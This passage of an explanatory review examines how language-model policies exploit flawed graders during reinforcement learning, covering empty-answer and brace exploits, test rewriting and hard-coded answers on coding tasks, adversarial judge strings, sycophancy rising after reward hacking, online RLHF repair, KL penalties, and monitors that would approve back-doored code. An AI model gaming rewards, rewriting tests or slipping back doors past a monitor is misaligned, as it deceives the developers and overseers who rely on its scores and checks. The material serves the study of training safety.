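Those step counts come from a small academic run, and other researchers have used far more samples. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using 8,192 samples per step. A rule-based checker graded each answer, and a language-model judge reviewed the ones it rejected. No one had planted any exploits. After about 450 steps, or 3.7 million samples, the training reward jumped while a separate evaluation by GPT-4o showed true performance falling. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol, such as a brace, or with long gibberish.

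The judge was the same one that was not exploited in the unplanted run of 76,800 samples. At the smaller model's natural rate, each step of 8,192 samples would contain about 0.9 empty answers, so the policy would collect 300 in roughly 340 steps. The 7-billion-parameter policy took about 450 steps on this set of problems, about 400 on a second mathematics set and about 200 on general science questions. The estimate is probably close to these figures partly by luck, because the larger policy's natural rate is unknown and could be quite different. But an exploit that was well out of reach in one experiment did appear in another with 48 times as many samples, which took about three days on 32 graphics processors.

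When Huang and colleagues replaced the judge with the general-purpose model from which they had fine-tuned it, they saw no exploitation, even though that model also accepted many empty answers in tests. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaws. Another possible explanation is that the original model rewards exploits less often. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepts a lone brace on 63% of problems and the original model on only 13%, so a policy that gave this answer equally often to both would be rewarded for it about a fifth as often by the original model.

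A larger batch may help the search less than the sample count implies. Training averages its update over the batch, so each exploit in a batch 100 times larger has a hundredth of the influence. In the simplified model above, the number of rewards needed grows in proportion to N, which cancels the gain from the extra samples. Developers can offset this by raising the learning rate or by making several smaller updates from each batch, as Huang and colleagues did. The figure of 108 steps is best read as the fast end of a range.

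Experiments on code suggest that, in practice, models find an exploit sooner when they draw more samples. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small models worked on programming problems whose tests had a known loophole. In one version, the policy could write its own test function, and in the other it could hard-code the answers to the visible examples. The paper counted hacking as starting at the first step where at least half of the samples used the loophole. Raising the number of samples per problem, within a range of 16 to 64, could make hacking start earlier.

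In the same runs, some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset than policies that had hacked less, which makes it harder to forecast onset from the starting rate alone. This need not contradict the results on exposure, which compare several exploits within one run, where the policy, problems and learning rate are the same. Across runs, those factors can outweigh the starting rate. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly draws on the company's experience with reinforcement learning to describe reward hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as badly specified rewards.

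### Exploits in the fine-tuning data

Before reinforcement learning, developers commonly fine-tune a policy on worked examples from a stronger model. If a few of those examples contain exploits, they can make the policy more likely to attempt exploits itself. This takes far less compute than drawing enough extra samples to find an exploit with a policy that rarely attempts one.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed this happening by accident. Its task gives the policy some numbers and a target, and asks for an expression that reaches the target using each number once. The policy can edit both the problem file and the test file, so it can cheat by changing the target or by making the test always pass. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, and kept those that passed the test, as is common practice. About 1.2% of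 the remaining 15,599 solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had produced unprompted when it couldn't find a real solution.

After fine-tuning on this data, the policies still almost never cheated. But most of the larger models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of them reached peak cheating rates of 80–90%, and one cheated on 96% of problems in its final evaluation. That model almost always rewrote the test, while a model that had learned to cheat without any examples of cheating changed the target to a number it could reach. The examples seem to have influenced both which exploit the policy found and how soon it found it. When the researchers removed the cheats from the data and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero throughout.

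The effect varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat after the same fine-tuning, and several smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. To test whether a higher share of cheats would change this, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 3 billion parameters on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. In all three, cheating rose most slowly at 5%. The planted exploits in mathematics followed a similar trend. With the four main judges, none of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at a 0.3% share led to exploitation, compared with two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%, though the trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

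Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, without any examples. A language model is much more likely to change an unreachable target than to write a lone brace, so natural rates for empty answers probably understate the rates for exploits like changing the target. The plausible wrong answers that fooled Yue and Vance's judge were common from the start, so a limited number of samples offers no protection against them.

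### Harder tasks

The difficulty of the task changes how much each rewarded exploit is worth. Lyu and colleagues trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight pass/fail rewards with a share q accepted, an accepted answer receives an advantage of

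√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An exploit's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight answers accepted, but only about 0.35 if it is one of seven accepted. The same exploit can therefore count seven times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

The experiment used a hard set of problems, which the policy got right about 17% of the time before training, and an easy set, which it got right about 76% of the time. All 12 runs with exploitation used the hard set. On the easy set, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation, although the judges accepted exploits equally often on both sets. At the start of training, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard problems that it had on the easy ones. The two sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

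This weakens the objection on problems that the policy often fails, where developers most need it to hold. A problem on which every answer is accepted contributes nothing to GRPO training, so developers have a reason to choose problems that the policy often fails. As the policy improves, they have to find harder ones to keep it learning.

The order of the problems may matter too. Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy problems, a popular choice, brought on hacking earlier than many other orders. They suggest this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few honest successes compete with an exploit. They also built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how hacking spreads between problems. Four orders chosen using the simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard orders, with slightly better honest performance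 before onset. A developer may therefore be able to train considerably longer with the same flawed grader before hacking begins.

### Testing with fewer samples than deployment

Testers face the same sampling limit as the policy. If they take 4,000 samples and see no example of a given exploit, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1 in 1,300. In a run with 256 samples per step, that rate means an exposure below 0.19, a tenth of the lowest level at which a pattern was exploited first. With 8,192 samples per step, the exposure could be as high as about 6, so testers need more samples when the training run uses more per step. Testing also covers only exploits that the testers can recognise.

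The gap is much wider between testing and public use. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries. Public use is also less forgiving than training, because a policy needs hundreds of rewarded exploits to change its behaviour, but a single failure can be enough to cause serious harm. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the harmful behaviour, the chance of at least one failure is

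1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Suppose one query in 10,000 has a 1% chance of causing a failure and the rest have none. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, while a million queries in deployment have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast the risk from queries too rare to appear in a test. They measure each query's probability of failure, p, even when no failure occurs, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value.

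Testers can also measure rare outputs by making them more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sampling from the altered model, and reweighting the results to match the original. This can estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many. To use the method on a grader's flaws, testers would have to know what kind of exploit to steer the model towards. OpenAI instead estimates how often its models misbehave by running them on prompts like those of real users, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this approach loses resolution once the behaviour is rare enough.

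The forecasts of Jones and colleagues cover at most a thousandfold increase in queries and assume that deployment queries resemble test queries. They are also for a model with fixed weights. A policy in training changes at every step, so a developer who relies on an exploit being rare has to keep measuring its frequency.

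## Selection only on outputs that earn reward

The third objection to treating training as a worst-case attacker makes two claims about why a grader's error may never affect a policy. The reach claim is that a policy mostly writes outputs like those it already writes, so it never submits most of the inputs that would fool its grader. The selection claim is that training strengthens an output only if it earns extra reward on a training prompt, and most errors don't lead to extra reward. The claims need separate evidence, because a policy may never write an output that would earn high reward, or may regularly write one that earns nothing extra.

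### The errors that training can reinforce

Let s(p, x), q(p, x) and b(p) be the grader's average score, the true quality and the baseline as before, but now for output x on a particular prompt p. Training directly reinforces an error only if four conditions hold:

1. p is one of the training prompts.
2. The policy writes x on p often enough for it to come up repeatedly during the run.
3. s(p, x) > q(p, x), so the output earns more than it deserves.
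4. s(p, x) > b(p), so it also earns more than the policy's average.

The reach claim depends on condition 2 and the selection claim on the other three. Together, the four conditions exclude almost all of the errors a judge might make. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model builds text from) allows 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens. If a judge wrongly accepted one in a million of them, it would have a billion errors at that length alone. A worst-case attacker could use any of these errors, while a run of 76,800 samples could include at most 76,800 of them.

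Condition 4 excludes more than it seems to. An empty phrase that a judge accepts on 30% of problems raises reward for a policy that solves 17% of them, but would lower it for a policy that solves 76%.

Harmful errors can fall outside the set. When a grader underrates a good output, condition 3 fails, so the error is not an exploit, but training still makes the good output rarer.

### Errors within the policy's reach

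Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, looked for errors that a policy might plausibly trigger by itself. Their judges read a question, a response and a reference answer, and reply "Yes" or "No". The search, which uses no gradients or hand-picked strings, starts from a question and a cue that introduces a solution. It takes the judge model's 300 most likely next tokens and extends them to strings of up to seven tokens, keeping only the most likely. It then tests which strings turn a "No" into a "Yes" when they replace the whole response.

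The researchers then measured how natural the strings were by their perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token. A model writes a string of n tokens and perplexity P with probability P⁻ⁿ. The most natural strings from the search had perplexities between 1 and 100, while three-token strings from a gradient-based attack had perplexities between 1 million and 100 million.

A three-token string with a perplexity of a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so no training run will sample it by chance. This is good evidence for the reach claim, since it rules out the strings that gradient attacks find. Low perplexity is weaker evidence that a policy will write a string. Three tokens at a perplexity of 100 have a probability of one in a million, so a run of 76,800 samples has about a 7% chance of producing them at least once. The policy must also stop right after the string for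 it to count as the whole answer.

How often a string works also depends heavily on whether it has to replace the answer. In a second test, the researchers added each string to the end of a wrong answer. The table shows the share of problems on which at least one string worked, averaged over four problem sets.

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
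| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |

Both columns overstate what one output can achieve, because they count a problem as a success if any of several hundred strings works on it. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on the MATH problem set, at least one of 936 strings succeeded on 99.85% of problems, but the best single string succeeded on 32.7%.

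The gap between the columns matters for selection. A policy that replaces its answer loses the chance of being right, so the exploit increases reward only if the judge accepts it more often than honest answers. Adding a string to the usual answer loses nothing if the judge still accepts the policy's correct answers, and it is a smaller change from what the policy already writes. Most of these judges resist this second kind of exploit better, which is fortunate for developers.

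Li, Wu and Liu also trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, without showing it any of the strings. Each run drew 8,000 samples over 500 steps, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of them. With the ordinary Qwen3-30B judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. They then hardened the judge by fine-tuning it to reject strings from the search, and none of the 20 runs with this judge collapsed. On MATH, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42.

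The policy mostly exploited the ordinary judge with empty answers, which made up 11,594 of the 13,190 answers that the judge wrongly accepted. One run produced coherent solutions until step 149, then its answers shrank quickly and were blank by step 170. An empty answer is easy to reach because the policy only has to end its response immediately. Hardening nearly eliminated this exploit too, leaving 74 accepted empty answers across the 20 runs.

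Two of the control experiments show more about which exploits a policy can reach, because tests with the attack strings predicted the wrong outcome in both. Omni-Judge accepted at least one string on 99.4% of MATH problems, but the small policy never wrote the strings that fool it, and training did not collapse. Another judge, general-verifier, accepted none of the strings on MATH, yet all five runs with it collapsed, and about half of all outputs were wrong answers that it accepted. Small models commonly produce unfinished solutions, and when a solution broke off before reaching an answer, this judge supplied the answer in its own reasoning and approved the solution.

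A low false-positive rate on known attacks is therefore a poor guide to what training will find. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a rate of zero in testing covers only the outputs tested. A worst-case guarantee would have covered both judges' errors, but a search for attack strings does not provide one. Testers might have caught the second flaw sooner by running the judge on the policy's own failed attempts.

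A policy with 7 billion parameters exploited the ordinary judge less than the small policy did. Its three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 wrongly accepted answers, all below the threshold for collapse. It solved more problems, which raises the baseline that an exploit has to beat. Three runs are too few to say whether this would continue with larger models.

### Training a policy to find errors

Reach and selection are easier to separate when two policies start from the same model but are rewarded for different things. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) come close to this comparison in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They started two policies from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the first, an ordinary policy, to raise a reward model's score, and kept training it for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They trained the second to find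 answers that the reward model overrates.

The attacking policy's reward used a second reward model as a rough check on quality. If R₁ is the target's score, R₂ the second model's score and T the target's average score for ordinary answers, the attacker received

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counted far more than a high score from the target. The constant C ensured that an answer below the threshold always earned less than one above it. Both policies learned from scores alone, without gradients through either reward model.

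An attack succeeded if the target preferred the policy's answer to a better one. The first row below uses a larger reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality. In the other rows, human evaluators compared the answers.

| Target reward model | Ordinary policy | Policy trained to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the experiment | 8.3% | 99.3% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | 20.0% | 100% |
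| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70 billion | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 17.7% | 78.9% |

The attacker found that the Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model rewarded text without punctuation. The ordinary policy's answers were often good, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

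The comparison is an imperfect measure of how much weaker ordinary training is. In the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, the attacker wrote four answers per prompt, and the researchers kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most. The ordinary policy trained for only 150 steps in that experiment and 240 in the others, so a longer run might have found more exploits. The success rate also counts only reversed rankings, and a policy that pads every answer slightly can lower average quality without producing many of them.

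Even so, the attacker's goal explains much of the difference. Under a stricter test, which required the answer to rank near the bottom in true quality, the attacker succeeded on 92.9% of prompts. It still succeeded on 73.3% when its answers were not filtered. Giving the two reward models equal weight instead reduced success to 16.4%. The ordinary policy succeeded on 2.9%.

These results support the selection claim and undermine the reach claim. A model of the same size, with the same kind of access, could write bad answers that fooled every reward model tested. The ordinary policy seldom wrote them because ordinary training doesn't reward answers for being bad, and good answers can also score highly. The protection therefore lasts only while the policy's goal and the available rewards stay the same.

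### Random and systematic errors

A grader's overall error rate is a poor guide to how much training can exploit the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, separates random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on some other property of the output, such as its format or a keyword, and a policy can learn to produce outputs with that property.

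Suppose a correct output deserves r = 1 and a wrong one r = 0. A grader with purely random errors accepts wrong outputs at rate f⁺ and rejects correct ones at rate f⁻. The expected reward is then

f⁺ + (1 − f⁺ − f⁻) r.

The baseline removes the constant f⁺, so the errors only shrink the learning signal. With both error rates at 20%, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and still favours correct answers.

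Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested training with errors of this kind on short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of answers, with a fixed probability called the noise rate. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.890 out of 1 with clean tests. Its score stayed within 0.01 of that at noise rates up to 20%, dropped by 0.02 at 30%, and fell substantially at 40% and above. The small differences are within the uncertainty. At 20% noise, for example, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

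These figures do not show that a grader can safely be wrong 20% of the time, because Plesner and colleagues did not model persistent blind spots in the main experiment. When they replaced the tests with language-model judges, the policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for clean tests. With the smaller judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the policy's real performance fell. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but one run per judge cannot establish the cause. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also finds that training tolerates noise only under some conditions, and that a grader that errs towards acceptance does more damage for the same amount of corruption.

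Systematic errors can also stay harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors in the tests for a public set of Python problems. The original suite has about three tests per problem, and a wrong program that passes them will pass every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, using either the original tests or a newer suite with about 105 tests per problem. After 400 steps, the policy trained with the stricter tests was only 0.20 percentage points better on new problems, and the data ruled out an advantage above 0.75 points at the 95% level.

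Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests and earned reward but failed the stricter suite, and confirmed that about 48% were actually wrong. But these failures were as common in the first steps as later in the run, and the model had written the same wrong programs before training. The failures did not become more common in two other small models either. At least at this scale, training preserved the starting model's mistakes but did not make them more frequent.

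### Errors on one prompt and errors on many

There is a theoretical reason to expect inheritance. Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. If π₀ is the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal policy is

π*(x | p) = π₀(x | p) e^{s(p, x)/β} / Z(p),

where Z(p) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two outputs with the same score keep their original odds. Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and writes a brace 0.01% of the time, and the grader fully accepts both. Even if training removes every rejected output, correct answers still outnumber braces by 4,000 to 1. The brace becomes more common, but only from 0.01% to 0.025%.

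Actual training departs from this formula, partly because the same weights answer every prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show how this can either amplify or suppress an error. Suppose the grader accepts a certain wrong answer on a share u of prompts, and the policy passes a share V of its attempts. Where the grader accepts the answer, it scores 1 − V above the baseline, and elsewhere it scores V below. If the policy writes the answer equally often on every prompt and the effects carry over equally between prompts, the average push is

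u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

Training then amplifies an error if it earns reward on a larger share of prompts than the policy currently passes, and suppresses it if that share is smaller. The policy's pass rate rises as it improves, so training can amplify an error early and suppress it later.

The planted exploits of Lyu and colleagues are consistent with the rule. One judge accepted the lone brace 63% of the time. That is higher than the policy's initial pass rate on the hard problems, where all the exploitation occurred, and lower than its pass rate on the easy ones.

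Li, Pandey and Chen tested the idea on a tiny model that answers 64 multiplication questions. The grader always accepted one wrong answer per question, so its error rate was constant, but they varied how many questions had the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, about 12.8% of accepted outputs were wrong. Training lowered that to 2.5% when every question had a different wrong answer, but raised it to 16.0% on average when all 64 had the same one.

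The increase is uncertain, since the median run ended at about 11%, below the starting level. But with a learning rate three times higher, the share rose in all ten runs with the common wrong answer, by an average of 60 percentage points. The difference between narrow and broad errors was more consistent than the direction of change, and it disappeared when each question had separate weights.

This may explain why Zhang's results differ from the collapses with empty answers. A particular bug passes the tests of one programming problem, whereas the same empty answer can earn reward on hundreds of mathematics problems. The initial share of exploits also matters. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), true performance fell throughout training when that share was 0.5, but rose throughout when it was 0.1.

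### Amplification without an adversary

In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Ben Pace argues that a system that works well under light pressure may fail under stronger optimization, because optimization amplifies the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Developers who fix one flaw and then relax are assuming that nothing more capable than they are will look for the next. Pace compares them to prison guards who start watching one office, only for the inmates to dig their tunnel from another.

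Selection can amplify a grader's errors without any intent to cause harm. Suppose a developer draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, where the score is the output's quality plus the grader's error. Quality and error vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With n = 10, the winner's quality is on average 1.09 above the mean, and the error inflates its score by another 1.09. With n = 1,000, both figures rise to 2.29, so selecting from more outputs increases the error but also improves the quality.

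The outcome is much worse if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one output in 1,000 has an extra error of 10. A batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such output, and when it does, selection almost always picks one. Selection therefore raises the frequency of this error from 0.1% of all outputs to about 63% of selected outputs, even though nobody was looking for it.

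The same calculation limits the argument. If the large error occurred once in a billion outputs, selecting from 1,000 would raise its frequency to only about one in a million. Under the KL formula, when scores lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than e^{1/β} times as likely as it was at the start. For β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so an output that starts at one in a billion stays below about one in 45,000. Training that favours outputs like past ones therefore does restrain amplification. But this limit applies to the ideal policy, and only when training includes the KL penalty. Zhang's runs, for example, did not use one.

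Repeated training also changes which outputs are similar to past ones, so a policy can gradually reach an unusual exploit if the grader rewards the intermediate steps. Suppose an exploit requires four unusual changes to a normal answer, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The probability of making all four at once is 10⁻¹². If each change raises the score by itself, training can make the first one common before the policy ever tries the second, and the whole exploit may take only a few thousand samples per stage. If the first three changes earn nothing, training can't build the exploit in stages.

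Pace's prison analogy leaves out this dependence on reward. Inmates have a reason to dig wherever no one is watching, but training selects only for score, so a behavior that earns no reward does not become more common just because it is hidden. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, says that developers need very low failure rates even without an adversary. He would rather prevent powerful adversarial optimization than defend against it, but warns that a random failure could turn into adversarial optimization.

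A broader form of the argument is about what AI systems know rather than the selection of extreme outputs. Capable systems are built to work out what is true, so if one of their developers' safety assumptions is false, they may discover that. This is a good reason to expect stronger models to know more about their graders' weaknesses. But this knowledge matters for the training-time optimizer only if it changes what the policy writes and how the grader scores it.

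### Errors that training leaves alone

Selection on reward would not affect some potentially catastrophic errors. In the examples below, a grader checks code and proposed actions during training, and developers later use it to monitor the deployed model.

| The grader's error | Why training does not reinforce it | What could still trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| It approves any program that contains a certain meaningless string | The policy never writes the string | An attacker, or a model, that discovers the string |
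| It approves dangerous commands on a type of computer system absent from training | No training prompt involves such a system | A deployed model that works on one |
| It gives a program with a hidden back door the same full score as a clean one | The back door earns no extra reward | A model with some other reason to write back doors |

The back door differs from the other two because the policy may already write one occasionally. Training does not favour it over a clean program, and the grader never penalises it, so under the KL formula its share of accepted programs does not change. If one accepted program in a million has a back door, a billion accepted programs contain about 1,000. A grading error can therefore be harmless in training but unacceptable in a monitor.

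All three protections depend on how the training-time optimizer works, and a run-time optimizer need not have the same limits. Random sampling will almost never produce a string with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, but a model that finds the string in a document can copy it with near certainty. A deployed model also receives prompts that were not in its training. If it has acquired a goal that a back door would serve, equal scores for clean and compromised programs won't deter it from inserting one, because the monitor will approve either program.

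## Repairing the grader and restraining the policy during training

A worst-case attacker searches for flaws in a fixed grader, but developers can change the grader while they train a policy. They can ask people to check the policy's latest outputs, retrain the grader on those judgements, and limit how much the policy changes in the meantime. If this works, the grader only needs to be accurate on outputs from policies close to the current one.

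### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this case in reply to Gleave and colleagues' warning about exploitable helpers. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model is trained on people's comparisons of pairs of outputs. In online RLHF, people keep comparing new outputs as the policy changes. The argument has five premises.

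1. During training, the reward model only has to score what the current policy writes, so on-policy robustness is enough.
2. If the policy learns an exploit, the exploit appears among the outputs that people compare, and they mark it down.
3. Retraining on those comparisons corrects the reward model around the current policy. Other exploits may remain, but the same process can correct them when they appear.
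4. A fragile reward model therefore costs extra comparisons, and does not make the final policy unsafe.
5. Developers can afford the extra comparisons. Greenblatt believes that larger models make better use of each one, and companies have commercial reasons to improve this further.

He extends the argument to debate and other methods in which AI systems help oversee AI systems, but only if the people who compare outputs are hard to fool and no single bad output can do irreversible harm. Where one output could be catastrophic, he notes that a reward model that is never badly wrong would be enough to filter outputs in deployment, which is a far stricter requirement.

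One cycle of repair might go as follows. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that end with a list of sources, even invented ones.

1. **Exploit.** At first, one answer in 1,000 has invented sources. These answers score well, and training raises their share to 2%.
2. **Label.** The developers draw 500 recent answers for comparison. About ten have invented sources, and the people who check them prefer the alternatives.
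3. **Retrain.** The reward model learns from these comparisons to give invented sources a low score.
4. **Continue.** Answers with invented sources now score below the policy's average, so further training makes them rarer.

At the original rate, a sample of 500 would have had a 39% chance of containing at least one invented list. The labels are therefore likely to miss an exploit while it is rare and catch it once it spreads. This is consistent with Greenblatt's argument, because a rare exploit has little effect on average quality.

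### Gleave's replies

Adam Gleave accepts much of this for ordinary RLHF. Developers deploy the policy and can discard the reward model, so its flaws don't matter if the feedback has produced a good policy. At worst, he says, training would move from one exploit to the next without settling, and produce a policy that is useless but probably not very dangerous. His objections are about the amount of data, the speed of repair and the limits of human judgement.

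The amount of data needed to repair the reward model depends on how widely each correction applies. Suppose a policy can exploit the reward model with any combination of 20 stylistic tricks. Twenty corrections are enough if each one teaches the reward model to ignore one trick, but about a million (2²⁰) are needed if each one covers only one exact combination. Gleave worries that real graders may be closer to the exponential case than the linear one. If so, developers might do just as well to drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

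He doubts that RLHF, which exposes a reward model to exploits by accident, will do better than deliberate adversarial training, which has left models vulnerable. The later Go experiments partly support him, since KataGo was still vulnerable to new attackers after nine rounds of repair. But a policy in online RLHF has only a short time to exploit the reward model before the next repair.

That time may still be too long. In the simplified model of growth used earlier, the time an exploit needs to take over is inversely proportional to its current rate. If an exploit at 0.1% is 100 steps from taking over, it is about five steps away once it reaches 2%, and a weekly round of labels would come too late. Li, Wu and Liu saw their policy collapse into blank answers in about 20 steps.

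Developers can pause training until the labels arrive, but then training can go only as fast as humans can label. Gleave expects this to matter most for superhuman performance. So far, he suggests, RLHF has mainly had to bring out abilities that a model already has. Teaching new ones would take many more steps, and fresh human data for all of them may be too expensive. But a model that can imitate many experts may already have most of the ability it needs, so a short period of RLHF might still be enough.

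More labels don't help when people can't judge the output. If a policy writes a proof or a large program that looks right but isn't, people may prefer it, and retraining on their labels then strengthens the reward model's error. Scalable oversight is meant for such cases, but its AI helpers can also have exploitable flaws. Gleave describes a possible solution in which a helper reproduces human judgements where people are reliable and outputs "I don't know" elsewhere, including on inputs designed to fool it. The oversight method would then have to resolve only the unknown cases. The helper would need to recognise adversarial inputs, which is an unsolved problem, though Gleave thinks it may be easier than full robustness.

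### Rolling the policy back

In the ordinary cycle, the policy keeps whatever it learned while the reward model was wrong. Gleave suggests avoiding this by saving a checkpoint, training the policy for a while, and collecting human comparisons of the result. The developers then retrain the reward model, restore the policy to the checkpoint, and repeat the stage. They move on only when people approve of what the policy has learned.

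If each stage took four attempts on average, training the policy would need four times as much computation, plus the extra labels. Gleave proposes using this slowdown to measure the practical effect of a fragile grader. The method still relies on people to notice exploits. Each new attempt also gives the policy another chance to find an exploit that people miss, and the developers would then keep that version of the policy.

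Whether rollback is worthwhile depends on how brief exploitation affects a policy. Greenblatt thinks it is mostly harmless. A policy that fools its reward model gives worse answers, which customers notice early, and he sees no clear reason why occasional training on varied exploits would change its behaviour elsewhere. Gleave worries that rewarding bad behaviour could build up a part of the policy that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or only teach it to fool the training process more skilfully. But his argument doesn't depend on this, and he says he would still worry about exploitable oversight if developers restarted the policy after every repair.

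An experiment by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), reported in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, gives some support to Gleave's worry. They trained a model to exploit a reward model on programming tasks, and its behaviour changed in another area too. Its rate of sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. However, the model was trained specifically to find exploits, and the experiment did not test whether a prompt correction would have undone the change.

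### What a KL penalty restrains

The other way to keep a grader accurate is to keep the policy close to where the grader was accurate to begin with. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is

D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₓ π(x) ln [ π(x) / π₀(x) ].

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, measured in nats, is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. If every output the new policy produces is ten times more likely than before, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward.

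Picking the best of n samples gives a sense of scale, because its KL cost has an exact formula when there are no ties.

1. Let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. For a random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. The best of n outputs has density nuⁿ⁻¹ at u, so its likelihood has changed by that factor.
3. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over winning outputs, which is ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u].
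4. For winning outputs, E[ln u] = −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this comes to 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. In an earlier example, selecting the best of 1,000 turned a rare, badly overrated output into the usual winner, so 5.9 nats can be enough for serious exploitation. A limit on KL divergence restricts the average change, and a policy can concentrate that change on a few outputs. In principle, a policy with the same KL divergence could write a one-in-a-billion exploit in almost a third of its answers, if it left the rest of its answers alone.

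### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before quality suffers. Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model and used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3-style policy against the smaller models and tracked the true reward. They fitted the formulas below, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are positive constants that differ between the two methods. Differentiating each formula gives the position of its peak.

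| Method | True reward | Peak | Back to the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | d = α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | d = e^{α/β − 1} | d = e^{α/β} |

For best of n, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. True reward peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. Choosing from more samples keeps raising the small model's score but lowers the true reward, which returns to its starting level at 25 nats. Reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples, so best of n is fairly gentle in practice. Reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy step by step without drawing that many samples per answer.

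The researchers chose the formula for best of n using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small values of d. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, since reinforcement learning had a much higher KL divergence than best of n at the same true reward.

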